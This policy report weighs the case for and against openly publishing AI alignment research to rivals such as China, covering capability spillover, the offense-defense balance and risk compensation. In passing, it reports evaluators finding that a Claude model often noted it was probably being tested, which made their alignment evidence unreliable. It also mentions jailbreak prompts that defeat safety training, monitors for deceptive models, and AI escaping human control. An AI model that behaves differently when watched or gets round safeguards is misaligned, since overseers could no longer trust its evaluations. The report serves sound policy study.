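# Open publication of alignment research as a channel of international AI safety cooperation

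## What is published and how it reaches foreign developers

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. AI companies, universities and government institutes publish much of it. Anyone, including engineers at competing companies in rival countries, can read the papers, download the software and copy the safety rules. No treaty provides for this, and usually no government has to approve it.

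The most important flow of research is between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Their governments have cooperated little on AI, which was first on the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Their scientists have worked together much more. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with Chinese colleagues than with colleagues from any other foreign country. But most American safety papers have no foreign author, so a Chinese developer who wants to use that work will usually first see it as a finished publication.

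People disagree about whether alignment research should continue to be published openly. Supporters see it as an inexpensive way to make everyone's systems safer, which matters because an accident in one country can hurt people in another. Critics worry that the same papers help a rival build stronger systems, or build them sooner.

### Alignment research and capability research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev drafted as lead writers with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". It covers checking whether the AI does so under other headings, such as risk assessment and verification. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a developer cannot tell whether an alignment method has worked without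 examining the model. In wider usage, alignment research therefore also includes interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations to explain its outputs) and dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon).

Capability research, by contrast, aims at models that can do more. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make the system do. To show that a model solves hard mathematics problems, a researcher needs only the solutions, but showing that a model will not help to build a weapon requires evidence about users who have not yet tried, including clever and hostile ones. Good average performance settles little here, because even if a model behaves well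 in 99.9% of tests, the safety claim depends on the remaining 0.1%.

Alignment research can also advance capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model better at following instructions, which counts as alignment, but also makes it a more useful product. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects "capability externalities". The overlap also affects measurement. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that chat models' scores on tests of alignment with human preferences correlate strongly with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" scores just by training a bigger model.

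*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging safety work by the ratio of safety to capability. Work passes if it makes a model safer at a given level of capability, but does not clearly pass if it raises safety and capability in step. This seems the right test for this report, although applying it to a particular paper takes judgement, and much published work is a mixed case.

### Papers, tools and frameworks

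Papers are the oldest and largest part of what developers publish. A typical paper describes a method, the experiments and how well the method worked. It may include code, or readers may have to rebuild everything from the description. Papers also report problems, which can be as useful as a method. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its own evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers in any country can read this and stop trusting similar tests of their own models without having to repeat Apollo's work.

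Published software and model components save recipients the work of rebuilding them. Two widely used testing platforms come from public bodies: Inspect, from the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot testing exercise on both, though neither platform began as an international project. For interpretability, the major release is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) published for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify it. The suite includes sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can often name. Google DeepMind believes it is the largest release of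 its kind by an AI laboratory. Few outside groups have the resources to repeat the work, which required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

A safety framework is a public document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Frameworks contain no code and usually no experiments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both published one by 2024. That year, 13 more developers agreed to publish their own under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. A framework mostly gives foreign readers a structure: a list of dangers worth testing for, an idea of where to set thresholds, and a rule that ties a test result to a decision. A foreign developer can easily copy the text, but to carry it out it needs the tests and people with the authority to delay a product.

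### From publication to effect

Publishing this work does not by itself make a foreign system safer. A team abroad has to find the work, reproduce it, adapt it to its own model, and keep using it when that becomes inconvenient. A hypothetical case shows how much can go wrong.

Suppose an American company publishes a monitor, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model seems to be deceiving the user. A developer in Hangzhou runs a popular chat assistant and would benefit from the monitor, but its engineers mostly follow work on making training cheaper. The paper describing the monitor appears in the same week as several hundred others, and nobody on the team opens it.

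Suppose instead that someone does rebuild the monitor from the description, and it performs barely better than chance. The American team had spent months learning which examples of deception make good training data, but had never thought to write this down. Such know-how, which people pick up by working beside those who already have it, is called tacit knowledge.

A foreign developer may get a published monitor working on the open model that the paper used, only to find that it raises alarms at random on her company's own assistant, which has a different internal structure. This is a common problem with interpretability tools, because a sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activity of one particular model. Using the tools takes work even on the models they fit. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the researchers could load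 some of the published components through a standard software library, but they had to pick out others by hand, layer by layer. For three of the models in the study, they knew of no public version of one kind of component. A company with a private model can learn the method from the published tools, but it has to train its own.

A developer might successfully run a monitor based on published research for three months, even though it slows each answer slightly. If a competitor then cuts its prices, the product team might switch the monitor off to save computing time. The performance, money or time a developer loses by making a model safer is called the alignment tax, and it applies to borrowed safeguards as well as home-made ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition draws people and computing effort towards capabilities and away from safety research. The paper's argument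 is about producing safety research rather than using it, but the same pressure would affect whoever has to maintain the monitor.

The last step may often fail, and not only abroad. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The Consensus calls for stronger incentives and accountability to close the gap between the best known methods and ordinary practice. For example, it describes the science of keeping child abuse material out of AI systems as comparatively mature, and attributes the difficulty to standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove.

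Losses along such a chain compound. If, hypothetically, three-quarters of teams got through each of the four steps, only about 32% would reach the end. The step most likely to fail also depends on the material. A testing platform needs almost no reproducing because teams can download it. A ready-made component is easy to obtain but hard to fit to another model. A framework is easy to adopt on paper, but commercial pressure tests whether developers follow it.

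Outsiders can also see some steps more easily than others. A foreign team that finds a paper may cite it, and one that reproduces a method may publish the result. But usually only the company knows whether it still runs a safeguard a year after launch. Evidence of uptake (the use of published work by a developer that did not produce it) will therefore tend to be strongest for the early steps, while the benefit depends on the last one.

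### Cooperation without an agreement

Calling all this international cooperation requires some care with the term. Bucknall and colleagues, who note that scholars do not agree on the definitions, treat cooperation as the overarching category that contains coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared viewpoints or agree to pursue common goals, but each works independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent without undertaking joint work. In collaboration, the parties pursue shared goals jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested a model together.

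One-way publication is neither coordination nor collaboration. When a company in San Francisco posts a paper and an engineer in Beijing reads it, they are not collaborating, as they would be if they wrote the paper together. They are not coordinating either, because they haven't acknowledged a common view or agreed on a goal, and the company may not know that the engineer exists. If cooperation consists of coordination and collaboration, then one-way publication is not cooperation either.

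Yet the same paper later counts something very similar as cooperation. It says that a country that leads in a technology may cooperate by "unilaterally sharing technology" if this serves its own interests and is technically feasible. Its example is the United States, which in the early 1960s gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. This is hard to reconcile with the formal definitions. The example also differs somewhat from publishing, because one government chose to inform another and both recognised the benefit, whereas a public paper is not addressed to anyone in particular.

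Publication alone is probably best understood as a unilateral act that can have some of the effects of cooperation. It can also become coordination once the other side responds. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is coordination in the strict sense because its contributors, who include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, endorse common research priorities that each can pursue at home.

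"Informal channel" describes publication better than "agreement" or "exchange" because nobody has promised to publish anything or to use what is published. An American company can stop publishing, and a Chinese company can ignore the work, without breaking any commitment to anyone in the other country. No inspector checks either company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sharing safety and security research among "trust-based mechanisms" for reducing a race between nations, along with soft commitments on sharing AI's benefits.

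Such a channel stays open because the parties find it worthwhile. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research products and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 edition compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information. The comparison is a little generous to publication, which can be one-way, while the two manufacturers cooperate in both directions.

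### State control

So far developers have decided what to publish, but a government could make that decision instead. In 2026 Americans publicly debated whether the government should take over AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposed half-ownership in early June, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued in July for going further. In November, journalist Spencer Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) called for seizure without compensation. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute in June, argued against every version, from "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) to "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing.

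State control varies in degree. At the lighter end is licensing, where a company stays private but needs permission to act. A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would be a step towards licensing. According to Heffernan (2026) in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece, it would freeze data centre construction until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release. Government contracts come next, because a large customer can attach conditions to its money.

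Part-ownership is a further step towards nationalization, and the US government already holds stakes in companies in neighbouring industries. CBS News, in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, that includes 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Proposals for AI companies vary widely in size. OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). The Sanders plan would take 50% through a one-time tax payable in stock. It would also give the government voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that it could block decisions it thought harmful. Fortune (2026) judged in June that the plan was unlikely to become law. The furthest option is full nationalization, with the state as sole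 owner.

How much of a company the government owns does not by itself determine who controls publication. A passive 5% holding would bring the Treasury a dividend but little say over what researchers post online. A licensing office that owned no shares could make secrecy a condition of the licence, if the law allowed it. Classification, which formally restricts information to people with security clearance, also does not require the government to own the company that produced the information.

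## The case for leaving alignment research open to rivals

The case for openness appeals to self-interest more than to generosity. Supporters argue that when an American company shows Chinese engineers how to make their models safer, it also protects Americans. The argument has five premises:

1. A serious AI failure in one country could harm people everywhere.
2. Foreign developers would use better safety methods if they had them.
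3. For much of the work, a written account is enough.
4. Publishing costs the publisher little.
5. Nobody has to sign a treaty, give anything in return or submit to inspection.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### A failure abroad would harm everyone

RAND, an American policy research institute, states this premise plainly in a cautious commentary, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which says the United States may wish to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety". RAND's examples of the danger include the spread of dangerous biotechnology, autonomous weapons failures that set off an international crisis, and large accidents in AI systems that the world economy has come to depend on.

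Governments have accepted the premise in general terms. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a 2023 AI safety summit and quoted by Bucknall and colleagues, calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) took a similar view of autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warns that unchecked global use of these weapons could escalate conflicts unintentionally. The commission saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing them responsibly. It wanted American officials to raise the need for rigorous testing with Russia, and with China if a suitable dialogue could start. The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, so concern about the safety of rivals' systems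 is not confined to people who favour disarmament.

OpenAI's chief executive has come close to the same premise of shared danger. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," and gave the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. The remedy he proposes there is a society-wide defence against pathogens of every kind, so the passage supports the premise but does not specifically support publication.

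The premise also doesn't hold for every failure. If a chatbot in Chengdu gives bad tax advice, the harm stays in Chengdu, so an American company that publishes a way to prevent it doesn't make Americans safer. The argument is strongest for methods that prevent severe failures. Bucknall and colleagues cite techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. They think a state could share these if doing so lowered overall global risk and revealed no sensitive commercial or security information.

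### Foreign developers would use better methods

A developer usually suffers from its own failures before anyone else does. If a company's coding assistant deletes customers' files, the customers leave, so the company has a reason to adopt a method that prevents this, wherever the method comes from.

This reasoning works best for ordinary failures, while the premise about shared danger mainly concerns catastrophic ones. A company that helped to cause a pandemic would suffer only a tiny part of the harm, and it might think the event too unlikely to plan for. Commercial self-interest alone may therefore lead foreign developers to adopt the methods that matter least to people in other countries. Developers would probably adopt the other methods only if their governments, staff or customers cared as well.

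There is some reason to think they might. In a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points to China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. He calls this record puzzling and doubts that China's rapid progress in AI must end in catastrophe. RAND adds that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and that senior staff at some Chinese institutions had expressed concern about planetary-scale risks.

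But aviation is an imperfect guide. When an airliner crashes, everyone knows, and investigators can usually trace the cause. A company that leaves out a safeguard against deceptive models might see nothing go wrong for years. Ding's examples are good evidence that Chinese institutions can meet demanding safety standards, but weaker evidence that a Chinese AI company would adopt a safeguard when no regulator asked for it.

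### A written account is enough for much of the work

RAND thinks China's researchers would eventually discover most of the same technical results as their American colleagues. If they can find a method themselves, they can presumably follow a paper that explains it.

The premise holds best for warnings and for rules about when to delay a release, because the published text contains everything a reader needs to use them. It is weaker for training methods that depend on tacit knowledge.

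Supporters can point to the nuclear locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that these early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising sensitive weapons information. But RAND also credits the exchange's success to earlier contact between experts on the two sides, so a description alone may not have been enough.

RAND advises the US government to favour non-technical subjects, such as risk-management rules, incident reporting and "red lines" (levels of dangerous capability or behaviour that call for greater concern). It recommends them because they reveal less about how to build a powerful model. They are also among the easiest to convey in writing. Even someone who shares RAND's caution about technical research could therefore support publishing most safety frameworks.

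### Publishing costs the publisher little

By the time a company considers publishing, it has already paid for the research. It can keep using a method after others learn it, and an additional reader in Beijing adds no expense.

OpenAI may also have domestic reasons to publish. Its *Public policy agenda*, from June 2026, supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on tests for catastrophic risks and on safety incidents. Anyone abroad can read a public report written for Californians, so the company could not keep it from Chinese developers without also keeping it from the American public. However, such reports are more likely to describe results than to explain methods in full, so the point applies to only part of what alignment researchers produce.

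A company that publishes a method also gives up its exclusive use. Supporters reply that the exclusivity would not last. If a Chinese team would work out the method by itself in nine months, an American company that publishes now loses at most a nine-month advantage. RAND sees some truth in this reply but does not find it decisive, because a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The same reasoning also limits the benefit of publishing, since it would make the Chinese team's models safer for only those nine months. Publishing is most valuable when rivals would otherwise take a long time to find the method, which is also when the publisher gives up the longest lead.

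Critics mainly worry that a safety paper could help a rival build a stronger model, and the argument so far does not account for this. OpenAI distinguished between safety and capability research in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". It also committed itself to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community", and did not limit that community by country. On this view, a company can keep its capability research private and still publish its safety research, provided it can tell them apart.

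The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it may not reflect the company's current views. Altman's principles, published that April, do not repeat the pledge to share safety research, though he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment problems before going further. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, a German news report from the same month, the company's emphasis had moved from safety and long-term risks towards social and economic questions.

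### No treaty, reciprocity or verification

Agreements to hold back a technology are difficult because each side can gain by cheating. If the United States and China both promised to train weaker models, the one that secretly broke its promise would get ahead. A speaker in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* says that giving alignment research time to catch up would require some way for countries to verify that everyone was following the same rules. In 2021 NSCAI judged that nobody could yet verify arms control for AI weapons. It also predicted that Russian or Chinese commitments under a ban on autonomous weapons "likely would be empty ones", in a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

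Publishing a safety method, by contrast, can be worthwhile even if the publisher gets nothing in return. If a Chinese developer uses the method, the world becomes slightly safer for the American publisher. If the developer ignores it, the publisher is roughly where it would have been anyway, apart from whatever it lost by publishing. Publishing is worthwhile as long as the expected reduction in harm outweighs that loss.

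A developer might, however, use a safety method as a reason to take more risks, for example by putting a still unreliable model in charge of something dangerous. The publisher could then end up worse off than if the developer had ignored the paper. The claim that publication needs no verification therefore assumes that recipients will not do this, or at least not often enough to cancel the benefit.

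Publication can also be much faster than diplomacy. A researcher can put a paper online in an afternoon, while the agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons took a meeting of the two presidents in November 2024.

### Scrutiny, further research and reach

Supporters also claim benefits that don't depend on a rival using the method.

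One reason to publish alignment research openly is that outsiders find errors. If a company keeps a safety method private, most of the people who check it will work for the same employer, share many of the same assumptions, and have more reason to be lenient than outsiders would. Outsiders are especially useful for testing a claim that nobody can make a model misbehave, because one success disproves it.

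Outsiders can also show that a method is less necessary than it seemed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared published autoencoders with components that the models already contained, and found the existing components nearly as easy to interpret. A developer anywhere who reads this might try those components first. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if every company had kept its autoencoders private.

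A company could get some of this benefit without Chinese readers by showing its work to vetted reviewers in friendly countries. This would catch some errors, but there would be fewer reviewers than with open publication, and someone would have to choose them. It would also exclude Chinese researchers, the most frequent foreign co-authors of American safety papers.

Other groups can also build on a published result in ways that help the original researchers. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, led by Kaiming He, introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks with many more layers. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as an example of work by a team in China that greatly advanced the field. It was capability research, but the same could happen with alignment research. A company in San Francisco could publish an alignment method, a group in Shanghai could improve it,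 and the company could then adopt the improvement.

This return flow depends on the Shanghai group publishing too, which nobody has promised. It may also be uneven. RAND judged in January 2025 that the United States quite clearly led China in technical safety work. If so, Americans would have had less to learn from Chinese papers than Chinese researchers had to learn from American ones. But RAND thought American policymakers could learn more from China's practical experience with incident reporting.

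Publication also reaches people whom no government would invite to talks. An official dialogue might include a few ministries and the largest companies, but it would probably leave out a start-up with 20 employees, a university group that modifies open models, or a developer in a country under sanctions. Researchers in rival countries who want to work together directly may have to check a partner's military links and consult sanctions lists, but they can read a public paper without vetting a partner. This wide reach is most valuable for dangers that a single careless developer could cause, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. If only the five biggest companies know about a safety method, any other developer could still release such a model.

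### Objections about feedback and obligation

Critics of relying on publication point out that a company learns little about whether anyone uses the research it publishes. Citations and downloads don't show whether a foreign developer still uses a safeguard, so the company may keep improving a method that nobody abroad uses while neglecting one that developers there need.

Supporters can rightly reply that a safeguard works whether or not its inventor knows who uses it, but the lack of feedback still causes two problems. If publication has any drawbacks, someone has to judge whether the benefits are larger, and without feedback that judgement is partly a guess. Governments also can't plan around safeguards that they can't observe. It would be reckless for American officials to relax their own defences on the assumption that Chinese companies had read the right papers. The lack of feedback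 is a good reason to look for other sources of information, including the expert meetings that RAND recommends for learning more about Chinese counterparts. It is a much weaker reason to stop publishing, since a company that withholds a paper learns even less about how foreigners would have used it.

The other objection is that openness creates no obligations. A Chinese company can read American safety research for ten years without owing anyone a reply, let alone a promise to delay a dangerous model. Negotiations can create relationships and expectations that make later agreements easier. RAND argues for engagement now partly because later cooperation may depend on it.

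Supporters reply that open publication imposes no obligations that a country could break. This is an advantage if NSCAI was right that Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be empty. A diplomatic quarrel might end a formal exchange programme, but Chinese engineers would still have the papers they had already downloaded.

This reply is persuasive about papers that are already public but less reassuring about future ones, because the publisher has no obligation either. OpenAI's two statements of principle show how a company can stop repeating a pledge without breaking an agreement with anyone. NSCAI's pessimism also concerned a weapons ban, and even there the commission thought some unverifiable promises could be useful. It wanted Russia and China to declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify such declarations, but the commission thought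 they could improve stability if they made each country less afraid that the others were building risky systems.

Some safety measures also require restraint rather than knowledge. If a test shows that a new model is dangerous, the developer may need to stop training it while a competitor carries on. A published paper can explain how to run the test, but it gives the developer no assurance that the competitor will stop too.

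## The case for restricting alignment research

A developer can use a rival's safety paper to make its own models safer, but the method might also help it improve its products or train a dangerous ability. A company that feels safer might also take risks it used to avoid. Someone can make these arguments for restricting publication and still agree that the safety methods work.

RAND raises a version of each concern in its commentary on China. The commentary advises American officials on what to discuss with their Chinese counterparts, so it applies to company publications only by extension. But a Chinese engineer can learn at least as much from a technical paper as from a meeting between officials, and the paper's publisher cannot control who reads it.

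### Safety methods that also improve products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of alignment research that also improves products. Without it, a model may respond to a question with more questions, because it has only learned to predict text and many web pages continue that way. A developer would have had good reason to adopt the method just to improve its product, whatever its views on safety.

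RAND calls the technique "directly dual use" because it works for any set of values. Developers can use it to make a model favour either freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

Interpretability research can help rivals less directly. According to RAND, interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made them more efficient. Suppose researchers find that a model uses a computationally demanding component mainly to look up and repeat earlier words. An engineer could then try a component that does only that job and needs less computation. RAND notes that the resulting systems are no safer, but that developers with fewer resources can build them more easily. Those developers include Chinese companies that cannot freely buy advanced chips because of American export controls. Published safety research could therefore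 partly undo the effect of those controls, which the United States adopted to protect its lead in AI.

Critics can make a similar point about research that reduces the alignment tax. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safer designs can perform worse. For example, requiring a model to reason in a form that people can read may make it less capable. The paper recommends finding ways to improve the safe design's performance. Supporters of openness would especially want to publish this work, because developers are more likely to adopt a safeguard that barely reduces performance. But a rival that already uses the safe design can use the same research to build a better model. The research helps safety by improving capability, so a publisher can't separate the two.

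*Safetywashing* measured how closely chat models' results on safety tests track their general capability. It combined each model's results on tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into a single capability score, then compared that score with the model's safety results. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, tests of alignment with human preferences are about as closely tied to capability as capability tests are to each other.

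More capable models score better on these alignment tests, but that could be true even if no alignment method had ever made a model more capable. The finding is therefore weaker evidence for restriction than it might seem. To measure spillover directly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a particular method and compare the capabilities of the two versions.

Supporters of openness can also reply that spillover depends on the type of work. *Safetywashing* cites methods that made models much harder to trick without necessarily improving their general capabilities. A company could publish such work and keep the rest private. But the researchers also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, and intuitive arguments were a poor guide. A company that wants to publish only low-spillover research would probably have to measure each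 method's spillover rather than infer it from the paper's topic.

### How four research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical safety research against four risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation might advance the world's most capable AI systems, help the rival catch up, or expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

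| Research area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

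Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. They rank best because they mostly codify what both sides already know, and writing them doesn't require access to a rival's AI system. Bucknall and colleagues see the main danger as political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to promote their own interests.

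Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Checking the claim doesn't make the system better, and the parties can agree in advance on what to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed foreign surveillance flights over members' territory but limited the cameras' resolution. Verification carries somewhat more risk than protocols because inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security, and a rival that helped design a mechanism could hide a flaw that let the rival cheat. The paper's suggested remedy is to develop such tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, so for verification, the security concern is a reason to publish.

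Publishing evaluation methods can be risky because a good test of a dangerous capability has to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing this can be useful elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which helps evaluators find out what a model can do but also improves its performance on many ordinary tasks. Some developers have built step-by-step reasoning into their models.

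Infrastructure has the worst ratings, but the category is broad. A rival could use shared computing power to train a dangerous model. Testing platforms such as Inspect are much less worrying, and Bucknall and colleagues think they probably reveal nothing sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues also stress that their ratings don't mean countries should avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

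The ratings are expert judgements about cooperation in general, not publication specifically. Posting a paper largely removes some of the risks, because a reader in Beijing gets no access to the company's computers and can't tamper with its software. It increases other risks, because a published evaluation reaches everyone, not just a chosen partner. The table also omits training from human feedback and interpretability, two of RAND's main examples of spillover. It provides good support for publishing safety frameworks and verification research, but little evidence about much of what alignment researchers produce.

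### Knowledge that helps attackers

Some alignment research explains how safeguards fail. A paper might describe a way around a model's refusals, or list questions that reveal whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Both defenders and attackers can learn from this. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which side gains more. It covers AI research in general, but its questions apply well to alignment.

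Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication does little harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, can't understand the paper, or lack the other resources they would need to use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem. But defenders also need a solution. Publication helps them more if it persuades additional people to look for one, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

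Flaws in ordinary software usually meet these criteria well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Physical locks meet the criteria less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear engineering is worse still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

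Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop recognising their colleagues by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

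They consider only security and deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing. They support their view with reasoning and individual cases rather than a count of harms that publications have caused.

Whether publishing alignment research does more good than harm can depend on how developers distribute their models. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes several chat assistants ignore their safety training. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can add a filter for all users at once, but a company that has released open weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the prompt could therefore make the first company's users safer while giving criminals a lasting way to misuse the second company's model.

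Dangerous-capability evaluations raise a different problem. RAND warns that a developer could use a test of offensive hacking ability to train that ability into a model. If a computer can grade the hacking tasks, the developer could have its model attempt them thousands of times and use the grades as rewards, so that training strengthens whatever worked. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even without training on the tasks, a developer who wants a dangerous capability can use the scores to track its progress. Tests for biological and chemical weapons may also contain specialist knowledge that is sensitive in itself.

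A publisher can reduce these dangers without keeping everything secret. It could describe how a test works and report the results, but share the questions only with vetted evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure systems that let people run an evaluation while keeping its data private. But outsiders can't fully check a test whose questions they haven't seen. Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish between publishing an insight, the code and a trained model, because each helps different people. A strong research group can use the insight to write the code itself, while a weaker group may have to wait for someone to release the code.

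A broader argument is that alignment helps people misuse AI even when a paper reveals no weakness, because they can't carry out a plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) applies this to hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task. A misaligned AI of this kind might take control from humanity, and so might whoever commands an aligned one. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An American critic could conclude that publishing these techniques would give a rival government AI that follows orders more reliably in surveillance or war.

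That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both misuse and loss of control severe dangers, so a country that kept its rival's AI misaligned to prevent misuse would accept a greater risk of losing control. They also think AI can in principle be aligned without making misuse more likely, and they recommend work on robustness and on methods for controlling AI systems. A publisher who accepted their argument would have reason to favour that research over methods that only make a model more obedient.

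### Safer systems and faster races

An appendix to Shevlane and Dafoe's paper extends their framework to careless as well as malicious use of a technology. Critics of open publication worry that safety research could encourage carelessness through risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once a protective measure makes each risky act safer. RAND compares safety methods to "seatbelts and brakes", which might help Chinese organisations develop AI faster and more dangerously. American officials had a similar worry about sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan.

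RAND is partly concerned about where people would use the technology. An army might refuse to rely on an AI system that fails one time in ten, but accept one that fails one time in a hundred. If the army then uses the system every day in a tense border region, the total number of dangerous failures could rise. RAND thinks such a system, safer but still unreliable, might start a military crisis. It adds that discussions of non-technical subjects, such as rules for managing risk, could have the same effect. So even the safety frameworks that Bucknall and colleagues rate highly aren't entirely free of the problem.

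Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied risk compensation in a mathematical model of AI competition. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how it works. Each company can build a more powerful system if it accepts a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough lets every company keep its current performance at a lower risk. But a company can also give up some of the added safety to improve performance, which makes it more likely to beat its competitors. In the model, competition can eliminate the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

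Whether safety research reduces risk depends on how careful companies were to begin with. A reckless company may already be building the most powerful system it can, in which case it can't practically turn extra safety into extra performance. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Safety research always reduces the risk from companies at the boundary. Companies that had been holding back out of caution are the most likely to respond by taking more risk, and only very large safety improvements are guaranteed to reduce the risk from them.

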